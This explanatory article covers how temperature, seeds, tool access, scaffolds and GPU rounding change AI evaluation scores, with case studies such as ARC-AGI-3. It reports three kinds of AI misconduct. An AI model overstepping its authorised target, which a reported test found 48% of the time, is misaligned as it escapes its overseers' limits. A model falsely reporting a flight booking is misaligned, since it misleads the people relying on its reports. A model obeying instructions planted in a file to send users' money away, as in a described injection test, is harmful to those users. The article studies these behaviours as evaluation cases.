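# How sampling randomness and tool access change the results of AI evaluations

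## What temperature and tool access do in a test

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a scoring rule to the output. Developers, government institutes and outside testers run these tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as repairing software. Safety tests measure whether it refuses or avoids harmful conduct, such as writing a phishing email. Both kinds usually produce a percentage, which readers tend to take as a fact about the model.

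A model's score also depends on how the evaluator set up the test. Temperature is a number that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each piece of text. Tool access determines whether the model can do anything besides write, such as search the web or run code. Changing either one may raise or lower the same model's score, or make the model behave more or less safely. The score may also change a little when the test is repeated with the same settings. An evaluator comparing two models has to separate these effects, which requires some knowledge of where each setting acts between the prompt and the score.

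### From a plain question to a score

A test consists of tasks, each with a fixed input and a criterion for success. An attempt is one try by a model at one task, and a run is one attempt at every task in the test. Many evaluators call an attempt a "trial", including Anthropic in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

The simplest task is a single question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The evaluator's software sends the question to the model as a prompt, and a grader decides whether the model's reply counts as a success. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. Here, a line of code that looks for "Canberra" is enough. Such code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer phrased in a way its author did not expect. A model that grades against a written rubric handles free text better, but Anthropic points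 out that its verdicts can vary from one pass to the next and need checking against human judgement. The evaluator then averages the verdicts over all the tasks.

Randomness enters while the model is producing its answer. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's programming guide *Advanced usage* gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which splits into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". To write each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

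The probability of a complete text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

The probability of each token depends on every token before it. An answer that opens with "Sydney" will continue differently from one that opens with "Canberra", and in a long piece of reasoning, one unlikely token near the start can change everything after it.

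### Temperature, cut-offs and seeds

Temperature acts on the step from scores to probabilities. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum over j of exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, and doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving them.

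| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but never their order. A token that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

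At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. This does not guarantee the most probable text overall, because a token that is slightly less likely now may lead to a much more likely continuation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that finding the single most probable sequence is not computationally tractable for such models. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical outputs in practice, because the hardware and serving software introduce some variation.

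Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a score of 2, "Sydney" 1 and "Melbourne" 0, and treat each name as one token. The chance of a correct answer is then 51% at T = 2, 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. If the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are swapped, the chance falls to 31% at T = 2, 24% at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. A lower temperature therefore raises accuracy on questions where the highest-scoring token is correct and reduces it where that token is wrong, so its effect on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. For answers hundreds of tokens long, the arithmetic is no longer this simple, and the effect can only be found by measuring it.

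Two further settings, top-k and top-p, remove improbable tokens before the draw. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each is very unlikely, but Holtzman and colleagues argue that together they carry enough probability that a model drawing from the full list will sooner or later pick one and drift into incoherence. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, which the same researchers proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them, while top-k always keeps the same number.

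In the three-token example at T = 1, a top-k of 2 drops the last token and leaves the others at about 73% and 27%. A top-p of 0.9 does the same, since the top two tokens together have 91% of the probability. At T = 2 they have only 81%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three tokens if the software applies the temperature first. An evaluator who changes the temperature but not top-p may therefore also change which tokens the cut-off removes.

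A random number generator makes the draw, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The same seed produces the same series of draws. Models behind a commercial interface may still give different outputs with the same seed. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a best effort, with outputs that will "mostly be identical" as long as the request and the company's server configuration stay the same. A seed is useful for replaying an attempt and looking for a bug. But ten attempts with one seed are at best ten copies of the same attempt, so they don't show how the model would have done on other draws.

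Some recent models don't let evaluators control these settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the makers of LiteLLM, a software library for calling models, OpenAI's flagship accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning mode is on. The provider presumably still samples tokens at some temperature, but the evaluator can neither choose nor report it.

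### Tools and the loop around the model

A tool is a function that the model can call during a test, such as a shell, a code runner, web search or a payment interface. The model receives a description of the tool in its input text and sends calls that another program carries out.

OpenAI's *Function calling* gives an example in which a program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris, along with the description of a tool named get_weather, which needs a location. The model returns a structured request containing the name get_weather and the location "Paris". The program runs the code behind that name and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the model the tool's description, the question, the request and the result, and the model writes a sentence with the answer. If the model had returned another request, the program would have run that one too and sent back the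 result.

A model doesn't run the tools it calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude receives a tool's description and the result of each call, but never the code that produces the result. For a few tools, such as web search, the developer's own servers run the code, and they may carry out several searches before the evaluator's program receives a response. Evaluators use the separation between model and code to replace real tools with simulations, so they can test whether a model will transfer stolen money without moving any.

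A tool's description matters even when the model never calls the tool. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the conversation, where they take up some of the limited text the model can process at once. A model that has search but doesn't use it therefore gets a different prompt from a model without search. The description's wording also affects when the model calls a tool. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model does so when the request matches the description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Anthropic also reports that Claude handles certain tools more reliably when they follow the formats it saw in training than when a custom tool does the same job. The evaluator can also require at least one call or forbid calls altogether. For these reasons, "with search" is too loose a label for a test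 setting. A tool condition is the exact set of tools, permissions and tool descriptions that the model gets in one arm of a test.

A scaffold, which Anthropic calls an agent harness, is the program that passes messages to the model, executes its tool calls and manages the conversation. The model and scaffold together make up an agent, and a score in an agent test reflects both. Two scaffolds can offer the same tools but differ in their instructions, in how many rounds they allow or in what they cut when the conversation grows too long.

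An attempt by an agent leaves behind much more than an answer. The full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain:

trajectory = C_1 + G_1 + R_1 + G_2 + R_2 + … + G_K + R_K

Here C_1 is the initial prompt, G_k is what the model generates in round k, R_k is what the tools return in that round, and the plus sign means "followed by". The formula applies when the scaffold only adds to the conversation. Temperature affects every G. Tool access determines which requests a G can usefully contain and whether there are any results R. Each round builds on the whole record so far, so a different draw in G_1 can produce a different search query, which returns different pages for the model to read before it writes G_2.

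*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a safety test of this form that government institutes from several countries ran together. In one group of tasks, a user asks for something harmless that involves, for example, reading a file, and the file contains a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent works inside a simple scaffold that prompts it to plan before each tool call and reflect on earlier ones, and every tool is simulated. Some of the public test sets that the institutes drew on had used a language model to simulate the tools. The institutes replaced it with hand-written code because a language model would have returned different results across attempts. When the agent stops, two judge models and then human annotators read the trajectory. The attempt passes if the planted instruction fails, but not if the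 agent simply refuses the harmless request. This rule keeps an agent from earning a perfect safety score by doing nothing.

Designers of agent tests also have to decide where the grader looks for the result. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the message will record a success.

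### Confounds and random error

Suppose an evaluator tests model A at temperature 0 without web search, and it scores 60%. A colleague tests model B on the same tasks at temperature 1 with web search, and it scores 70%. They can't tell from these scores whether B is the better model, because the temperature and search access also differed.

These scores don't show which model is better, because at least three explanations fit them exactly. B may really be ten points better. The two models may be equally good, with search adding twelve points and the higher temperature taking away two. Or A may be five points better, with search adding fifteen points to B's score and temperature making no difference. Temperature and search are confounds here, meaning factors that change along with the one under study and could themselves explain the difference found. A change of scaffold or grader between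 the two tests would create the same problem.

It is tempting to answer that the evaluators should repeat their tests. Repetition does cure one problem. Five runs of model B under its own settings might give 68, 73, 69, 71 and 69%, because the draws fall differently each time. This is random error. It pushes some runs up and others down, and over many runs it averages out, here to 70%. One can write the score of a run as

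score = model's average under reference settings + shift from the actual settings + random error

and averaging over runs shrinks only the last term. If search adds twelve points, it adds twelve points on average in a set of five runs and in a set of five hundred. More repetition would give the colleague an ever more precise figure for model B at temperature 1 with search, and still no information about model B without it. The gain in precision can even mislead, since a narrow margin of error makes the ten-point gap look solid. What helps is a different test, such as running model A at temperature 1 with the same search tool.

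Temperature appears in two of the three terms in this scheme. It affects how much repeated attempts differ from one another, and it can also change the average, as it did when the chance of answering "Canberra" rose from 67% to 87%. An evaluator who treats temperature only as noise, and relies on repetition to average it out, will miss the change in the average.

A setting can change a score without making it wrong. If people will use model B with search, they need its score with search, and the only mistake is to credit the model with what the search tool contributed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same group of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and sampling settings can differ,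 because an evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may have good reason to tune them for each model.

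## Deciding what the score should describe

Whether to tune the settings for each model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A bank that plans to use a model on its customer help desk wants to know how often customers will get wrong answers, so it should test the model at the temperature and with the tools that the help desk will use. A government institute may want to know whether the same model could help a skilled attacker break into a computer network. An attacker would use better tools than the help desk's, so the institute has to test with better tools too. The two scores may differ widely, even though both evaluators chose the right settings for their purpose.

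Most evaluators want to answer one of four questions. The table lists the settings that follow from each, including reasoning effort, which on many current models controls how much text the model writes for itself before it answers.

| Question | Temperature, effort and attempts | Tools and scaffold | What to hold equal between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the product behave in ordinary use? | The product's own values, one attempt per request | The product's own, with its safeguards on | Tasks and grader only |
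| What is the most the model can do? | Whatever works best in trial runs, with long reasoning and several attempts | The best that the people of concern could put together | Tasks, grader and the work put into tuning |
| How badly can it behave? | Several temperatures, many attempts | Tools that make the harm possible | Tasks, grader, permissions and safeguards |
| Which of two models is better? | Shared values, or each model's recommended ones | One scaffold for both, or each developer's own | Tasks, grader, and limits on time, tokens or money |

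### Ordinary use, best performance and worst behaviour

Leaving every setting alone may not be enough for an evaluator who studies ordinary use, because defaults change between model versions. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a request with no instruction about "thinking", the company's name for private reasoning, runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. Identical code would therefore test the older model without reasoning and the newer one with it. The result would show what a developer gets by swapping the models and changing nothing else, but not how much of the gain came from the newer model and how much from the reasoning.

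Anthropic also offers an automatic fallback, in which its servers can pass a cybersecurity request to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier makes Opus 5 refuse it. If a product uses this feature, a test of ordinary use should count Opus 4.8's answer, because users would receive it. A test of what Opus 5 can do should not credit Opus 5 with that answer.

Testing for the most a model can do requires elicitation, which means getting it to show its full ability. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator set up the test badly. Seah and colleagues describe three checks from the cybersecurity half of the government institutes' joint exercise. Their baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They recommend trying different settings on a few representative tasks before the full test, because their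 two models responded differently to temperature and to the number of attempts. They also recommend a token limit high enough that raising it further hardly helps. Doubling theirs produced almost no extra successes, though they warn that more capable models may make better use of extra tokens. The third check is whether success was possible at all. The two models ran into bugs in the virtual machine on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks still had other solutions, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

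An evaluator who tries ten settings and keeps the best one should choose it on tasks that do not count towards the final score. Otherwise part of the winning score will be due to luck. The highest effort level is not always the best choice. Anthropic advises developers to test the "max" level of Opus 5 for demanding work, but says that it can lead the model to overthink simpler tasks. The evaluator's result is a lower limit on the model's ability, since somebody else may find a better setup.

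Tests of bad behaviour also aim at an extreme, but the evaluator has to decide whether to leave on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The score describes the model and its safeguards together if they are on, and the model alone if they are off. The fraud and data-leak half of the exercise by Seah and colleagues used a simple agent with minimal guardrails to bring out these basic problems. Similarly, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, without production safeguards to see whether it would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. It did so 48% of the time. That figure is not an estimate of how often Sol's users would have seen such behaviour, and an evaluator could compare it fairly only with another model's rate without safeguards.

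### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

For some developers, the choice of settings is partly a regulatory matter. In July 2025, the European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, which the Commission classes as general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

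According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation, where a weak setup hides an ability that the model has, and deception by the model during the test. They must also match the capabilities of those who might misuse the model and the context in which it is expected to be used. The example measures are adapting the computing power spent during the test, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and prompt engineering, but they don't include temperature.

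A single test condition will seldom match both the expected use of a model and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. If a developer plans to sell a model with web search and a code runner, a test of expected use needs to include those tools. If the developer is also worried about a criminal group that could write its own scaffold and attach hacking software, the ordinary product setup does not match what that group could do.

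In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories to the Code recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A low score from a weak setup will rarely be conclusive, because the setup may be the reason for the score. But if a model completes a dangerous task even with poor tools, the evaluator knows that it has the ability.

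### Ranking models under equal or recommended settings

To answer the fourth question, which of two models is better, the evaluator can give every model the same settings. Alternatively, the evaluator can run each model with the settings that its developer recommends or that worked best in trial runs.

Using identical settings for every model removes confounds such as differences in scaffold, tools or limits. It also prevents a developer from raising a model's rank with a better scaffold, and the evaluator does not have to decide how much to tune each model.

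But using the same settings for every model can still favor one of them. Of the two open-source models in the cybersecurity tests by Seah and colleagues, Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while Model E was largely unaffected. As a hypothetical example, suppose Model E solves 50% of the tasks at every temperature, and Model F solves 55% at temperature 0.2 and 45% at temperature 1. E leads by five points if both run at temperature 1, but F leads by five if each runs at its best temperature. Choosing a single temperature for all models therefore partly determines the ranking.

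The same label can also refer to different settings. Anthropic's recent Opus models all have an effort level called "high", but the company changed how many tokens each level uses between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. It advises developers to retest the levels when they switch models.

Recommended settings avoid this mismatch and come closer to what users get, but the resulting score measures the model together with the developer's software and settings. If the developer of model A has built better software for managing long conversations than the developer of model B, A may score higher without being the better model. Developers also have an interest in recommending whatever raises their scores, and the evaluator has to distinguish recommended settings from solutions made for the test. The scores can still help a customer choose between two products, because the customer will buy the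 whole package, but a researcher can't use them to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Humans can solve all of the games, though players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

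The lower score comes from the Standard scaffold, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model. With it, the model can carry notes from turn to turn but has to decide what to write down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

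OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows why this matters. The company's researchers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

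ARC Prize considers Standard scores directly comparable because every developer's model uses the same interface, so a gap between two scores cannot come from one company's better context management. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, choosing for itself what to remember. Astra's 62.7% measures how well it plays with an interface that wasn't built for it, and its 99.9% how well it plays with OpenAI's software around it.

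The two headline scores differ in one more respect. Astra got 62.7% at the "max" level of reasoning effort and 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize published results for all levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter adds 36 points when both scaffolds run at "max" effort and 45 points when both run at "high", compared with the 37-point gap between the two headline scores. The scaffold also affects how much effort matters. The best and worst effort levels are 45 points apart under the Standard scaffold but three points apart under the Provider Adapter, partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to differ. Small gaps in the table mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single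 run for each score. The 1.3-point lead of "high" over "max" may be chance.

Many readers nevertheless saw a comparison that mixed the scaffolds. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the figures that spread most widely were Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, and that its own launch coverage had repeated them without the caveat. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold. The mixed comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the two models' Standard scores give 55. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings isn't comparable with Astra's scores either, because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize describes as harder than the semi-private games used for Astra's scores.

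OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, since ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use both. The company benefits from that advice, but its reasoning is sound, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and a scaffold that deletes this reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar position. ARC Prize originally argued for a neutral scaffold to address a different problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the foundation wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system for the task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is good evidence against scaffolds made for particular games, but weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, whose features OpenAI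 built for long conversations of any kind.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each with its scaffold. A buyer of OpenAI's system should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, and someone comparing models across developers should start from the Standard score.

The model can't run code in either condition. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default, and it avoids web search in particular because searches could leak its private tasks. But it tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code and wrote maze solvers and search algorithms for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It also points out that the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the results don't compare the model with people under equal conditions.

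### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Both policies assume that evaluators can choose the settings, but they often can no longer choose the temperature. The table shows whether they can set it for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to the companies' documentation from autumn 2026.

| Model | Can the evaluator set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
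| Claude Fable 5.2 | No, Anthropic tells developers to leave it out |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No, the request returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The request can return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently yes |

The OpenAI rows follow from two rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none", and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". (ARC Prize's results include a row for Astra at "none", which outside testers could not reproduce under these rules.) On the other three models, an evaluator can vary the temperature only after switching off the reasoning. Comparing Luna at a low temperature with Luna at its default settings would therefore change both the temperature and the reasoning.

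Claude Opus 5 returns an error if temperature, top-p or top-k is set to anything other than its default. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling settings among those that Sonnet 5.5 rejects, and Anthropic advises omitting them for Fable 5.2. The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is an inference from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which mention requests to that model with a non-default temperature. According to the same notes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also return an error if a developer tries to force them to call a tool.

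An evaluator who gets an error at least knows that the setting had no effect. A service that silently ignores the temperature, as OpenRouter's guide describes for Claude Sonnet 5, is more dangerous because the evaluator may report a temperature that the model never used.

Recommended temperatures have largely disappeared along with the setting. In mid-2025, Anthropic still gave a default of 1.0 in a range from 0 to 1, and advised values near 0 for analytical or multiple-choice tasks and near 1 for creative ones. Its models with a locked temperature allow only the default. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own computers control the sampling software and can still choose any temperature.

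A ranking that includes both models with a locked temperature and models with an adjustable one cannot hold temperature equal. The evaluator can give all the models the same tools, scaffold and limits, but has to accept the developer's temperature for the locked models. By repeating attempts, the evaluator can still measure how much a locked model's results vary, but not how much of that variation a lower temperature would remove.

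## Finding the sources of randomness

Sampling is only one reason the same model can get a different score the next day. The server may round a number differently, or the provider may have moved the model to other hardware. A search tool may return different pages, and a language model used as a grader may judge the same answer differently. Engineers call it nondeterminism when a model gives different outputs for the same input and settings. An evaluator who knows where the variation comes from can tell how much of it will average out over more attempts and how much comes from a change in the system under test.

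### Sampling and seeds

Setting the temperature to 0 turns sampling off only if the model still applies the setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent 70 prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a certain requirement. Suzuki accessed each model by two routes, such as the developer's own interface and a cloud platform, for a total of 14 deployments. Eight rejected temperature 0. Google's four accepted it but ignore it, according to the company's documentation. Only the two Claude Haiku 4.5 deployments ran at temperature 0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores the setting.

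A rough way to check whether a temperature setting of 0 took effect is to send the same open-ended prompt several times and see where the replies start to differ. At temperature 0, replies often match for dozens of tokens before they differ. If they differ from the first few words, the setting probably had no effect.

The same seed can give different outputs, because it fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities that the software applies them to. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a probability of 66.52% at temperature 1. The software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "Canberra" if the number is below 0.6652. A draw of 0.6653 then gives "Sydney". If a rounding difference raises the probability of "Canberra" to 66.54%, the same draw gives "Canberra".

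With a hosted model, the evaluator also can't see whether the seed reached the model. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a small test in which the researchers re-sent three requests, unchanged and with the same seed, to a model on another company's servers at temperature 1. None of the four comparisons gave the same output, while 34 of 34 calls did on a server the researchers controlled. The researchers could not rule out that the host had discarded the seed.

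OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint, which changes when the company updates its server configuration, perhaps a few times a year. When it changes, old seeds may no longer reproduce old outputs. But Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that it tends to increase with the maximum output length.

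### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

An early systematic study of the problem came from Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. On some sets, the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. (The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70%, but that compares two imaginary runs, one made up of the best answer to every question and one made up of the worst.)

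Much of the variation in the model's wording did not change its answers. On a set about joke versions of film and band names, GPT-4o picked the same option all ten times on 95% of the questions, but it did not write the same text all ten times on any of them. On college mathematics, it picked the same option all ten times on only half of the questions. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because they didn't control the servers. But when they ran the smallest Llama model on their own machines without the usual optimizations for speed, its outputs were identical. They suspected techniques such as batching, where a server processes several users' requests together.

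Batching matters because computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds seven copies of 0.004 to 1.00, one at a time. The first addition gives 1.004, which the computer rounds to 1.00. The same happens with each later addition, so the total is still 1.00.

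Now let two processor cores share the sum. The first core adds 1.00 and three copies of 0.004 and gets 1.00. The second adds the remaining four copies and gets 0.016. Together they make 1.016, which rounds to 1.02. (The exact total is 1.028, so both results are wrong.)

A graphics processor, or GPU, has many cores, and the software is designed to keep them all in use. In a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. The number of requests on the server can therefore determine the order of addition. Suppose the sum above is the score of token A, and its only close competitor, token B, scores 1.01 in both batches. Greedy decoding then picks B in the large batch and A in the small one. The model continues from different text in each case, so the rest of the two outputs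 can be completely different.

Real models work with little more precision than this example. Many run in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported one such flip in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one greedy attempt, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another attempt with the same text so far, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

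Such near-ties are rare for any single token but common over a whole answer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million tokens from three open-weight models in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. At about 1% of them, the two highest scores were within 0.1 of each other, which makes the leading token at most about 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have about ten near-ties. This helps explain why results from reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, are especially hard to reproduce.

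*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), shows that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The team asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, with 1,000 tokens per completion. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the parts of the software that add numbers with batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

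According to the same post, the outputs vary because the set of requests on the server changes as other people use it. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same outputs. This corrects a popular explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that the variation arises because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU which repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and that a language model normally produces its output without any operation in which the finishing order matters.

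Suzuki tested the effect of batch invariance by turning it on and off on one server while eight programs sent requests at the same time. With it on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5.

### Hardware, hosts and model versions

Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding affects scores. They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for two mathematics tests. FP32 is a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits.

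| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure appears in the abstract as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This is a standard deviation, so the best and worst of the 12 setups must have been at least 17 points apart. The gap is large, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Gains and losses mostly cancel out over the 500 problems of MATH500, even though more than 90% of the first model's outputs differed between setups.

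When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead, they concluded that evaluators using BF16 may need substantially more runs. Their figures only weakly support this. With 16 runs of AIME'24 per setup, the BF16 averages had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points across setups. Sixteen runs of 30 problems make 480 attempts, and if a model solved each problem half the time, random sampling alone would give the average a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Rounding affects which output a given seed produces, but it probably changes the chance of a correct answer very little. It matters less to an evaluator who averages many samples than to one who relies on a single greedy run.

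Changing the hardware can also shift results in a way that repeated runs won't reveal. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU under greedy decoding and found that at least one pair produced different text for 31–100% of problems, depending on the model and test. When Suzuki moved a document-checking system to another GPU model, 30 of 650 verdicts changed although the prompts were identical. Eleven days later, a second machine with the new GPU model reproduced all the new verdicts. Someone who repeated the test on either machine would have seen no variation. Spreading a model over more GPUs can also change its outputs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) treats this as a problem that batch invariance doesn't solve.

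With a hosted model, the evaluator usually doesn't know the hardware. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of image-reading models, warns that providers may even serve one model name at several levels of numerical precision. The study fixed the provider and precision for its open-weight models, because a switch halfway through would have looked like an effect of the experiment.

Suzuki's results show that the route to a model can affect how often its text changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its text on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on 2 through Amazon's. Its verdict changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's and on none through Amazon's, a gap small enough to be chance. For the other six models, Suzuki detected no difference between routes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs within a day. On one or two prompts, depending on the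 route, its verdict changed from the first day to the second, although the model's name stayed the same. A test run on a single day would have missed those changes.

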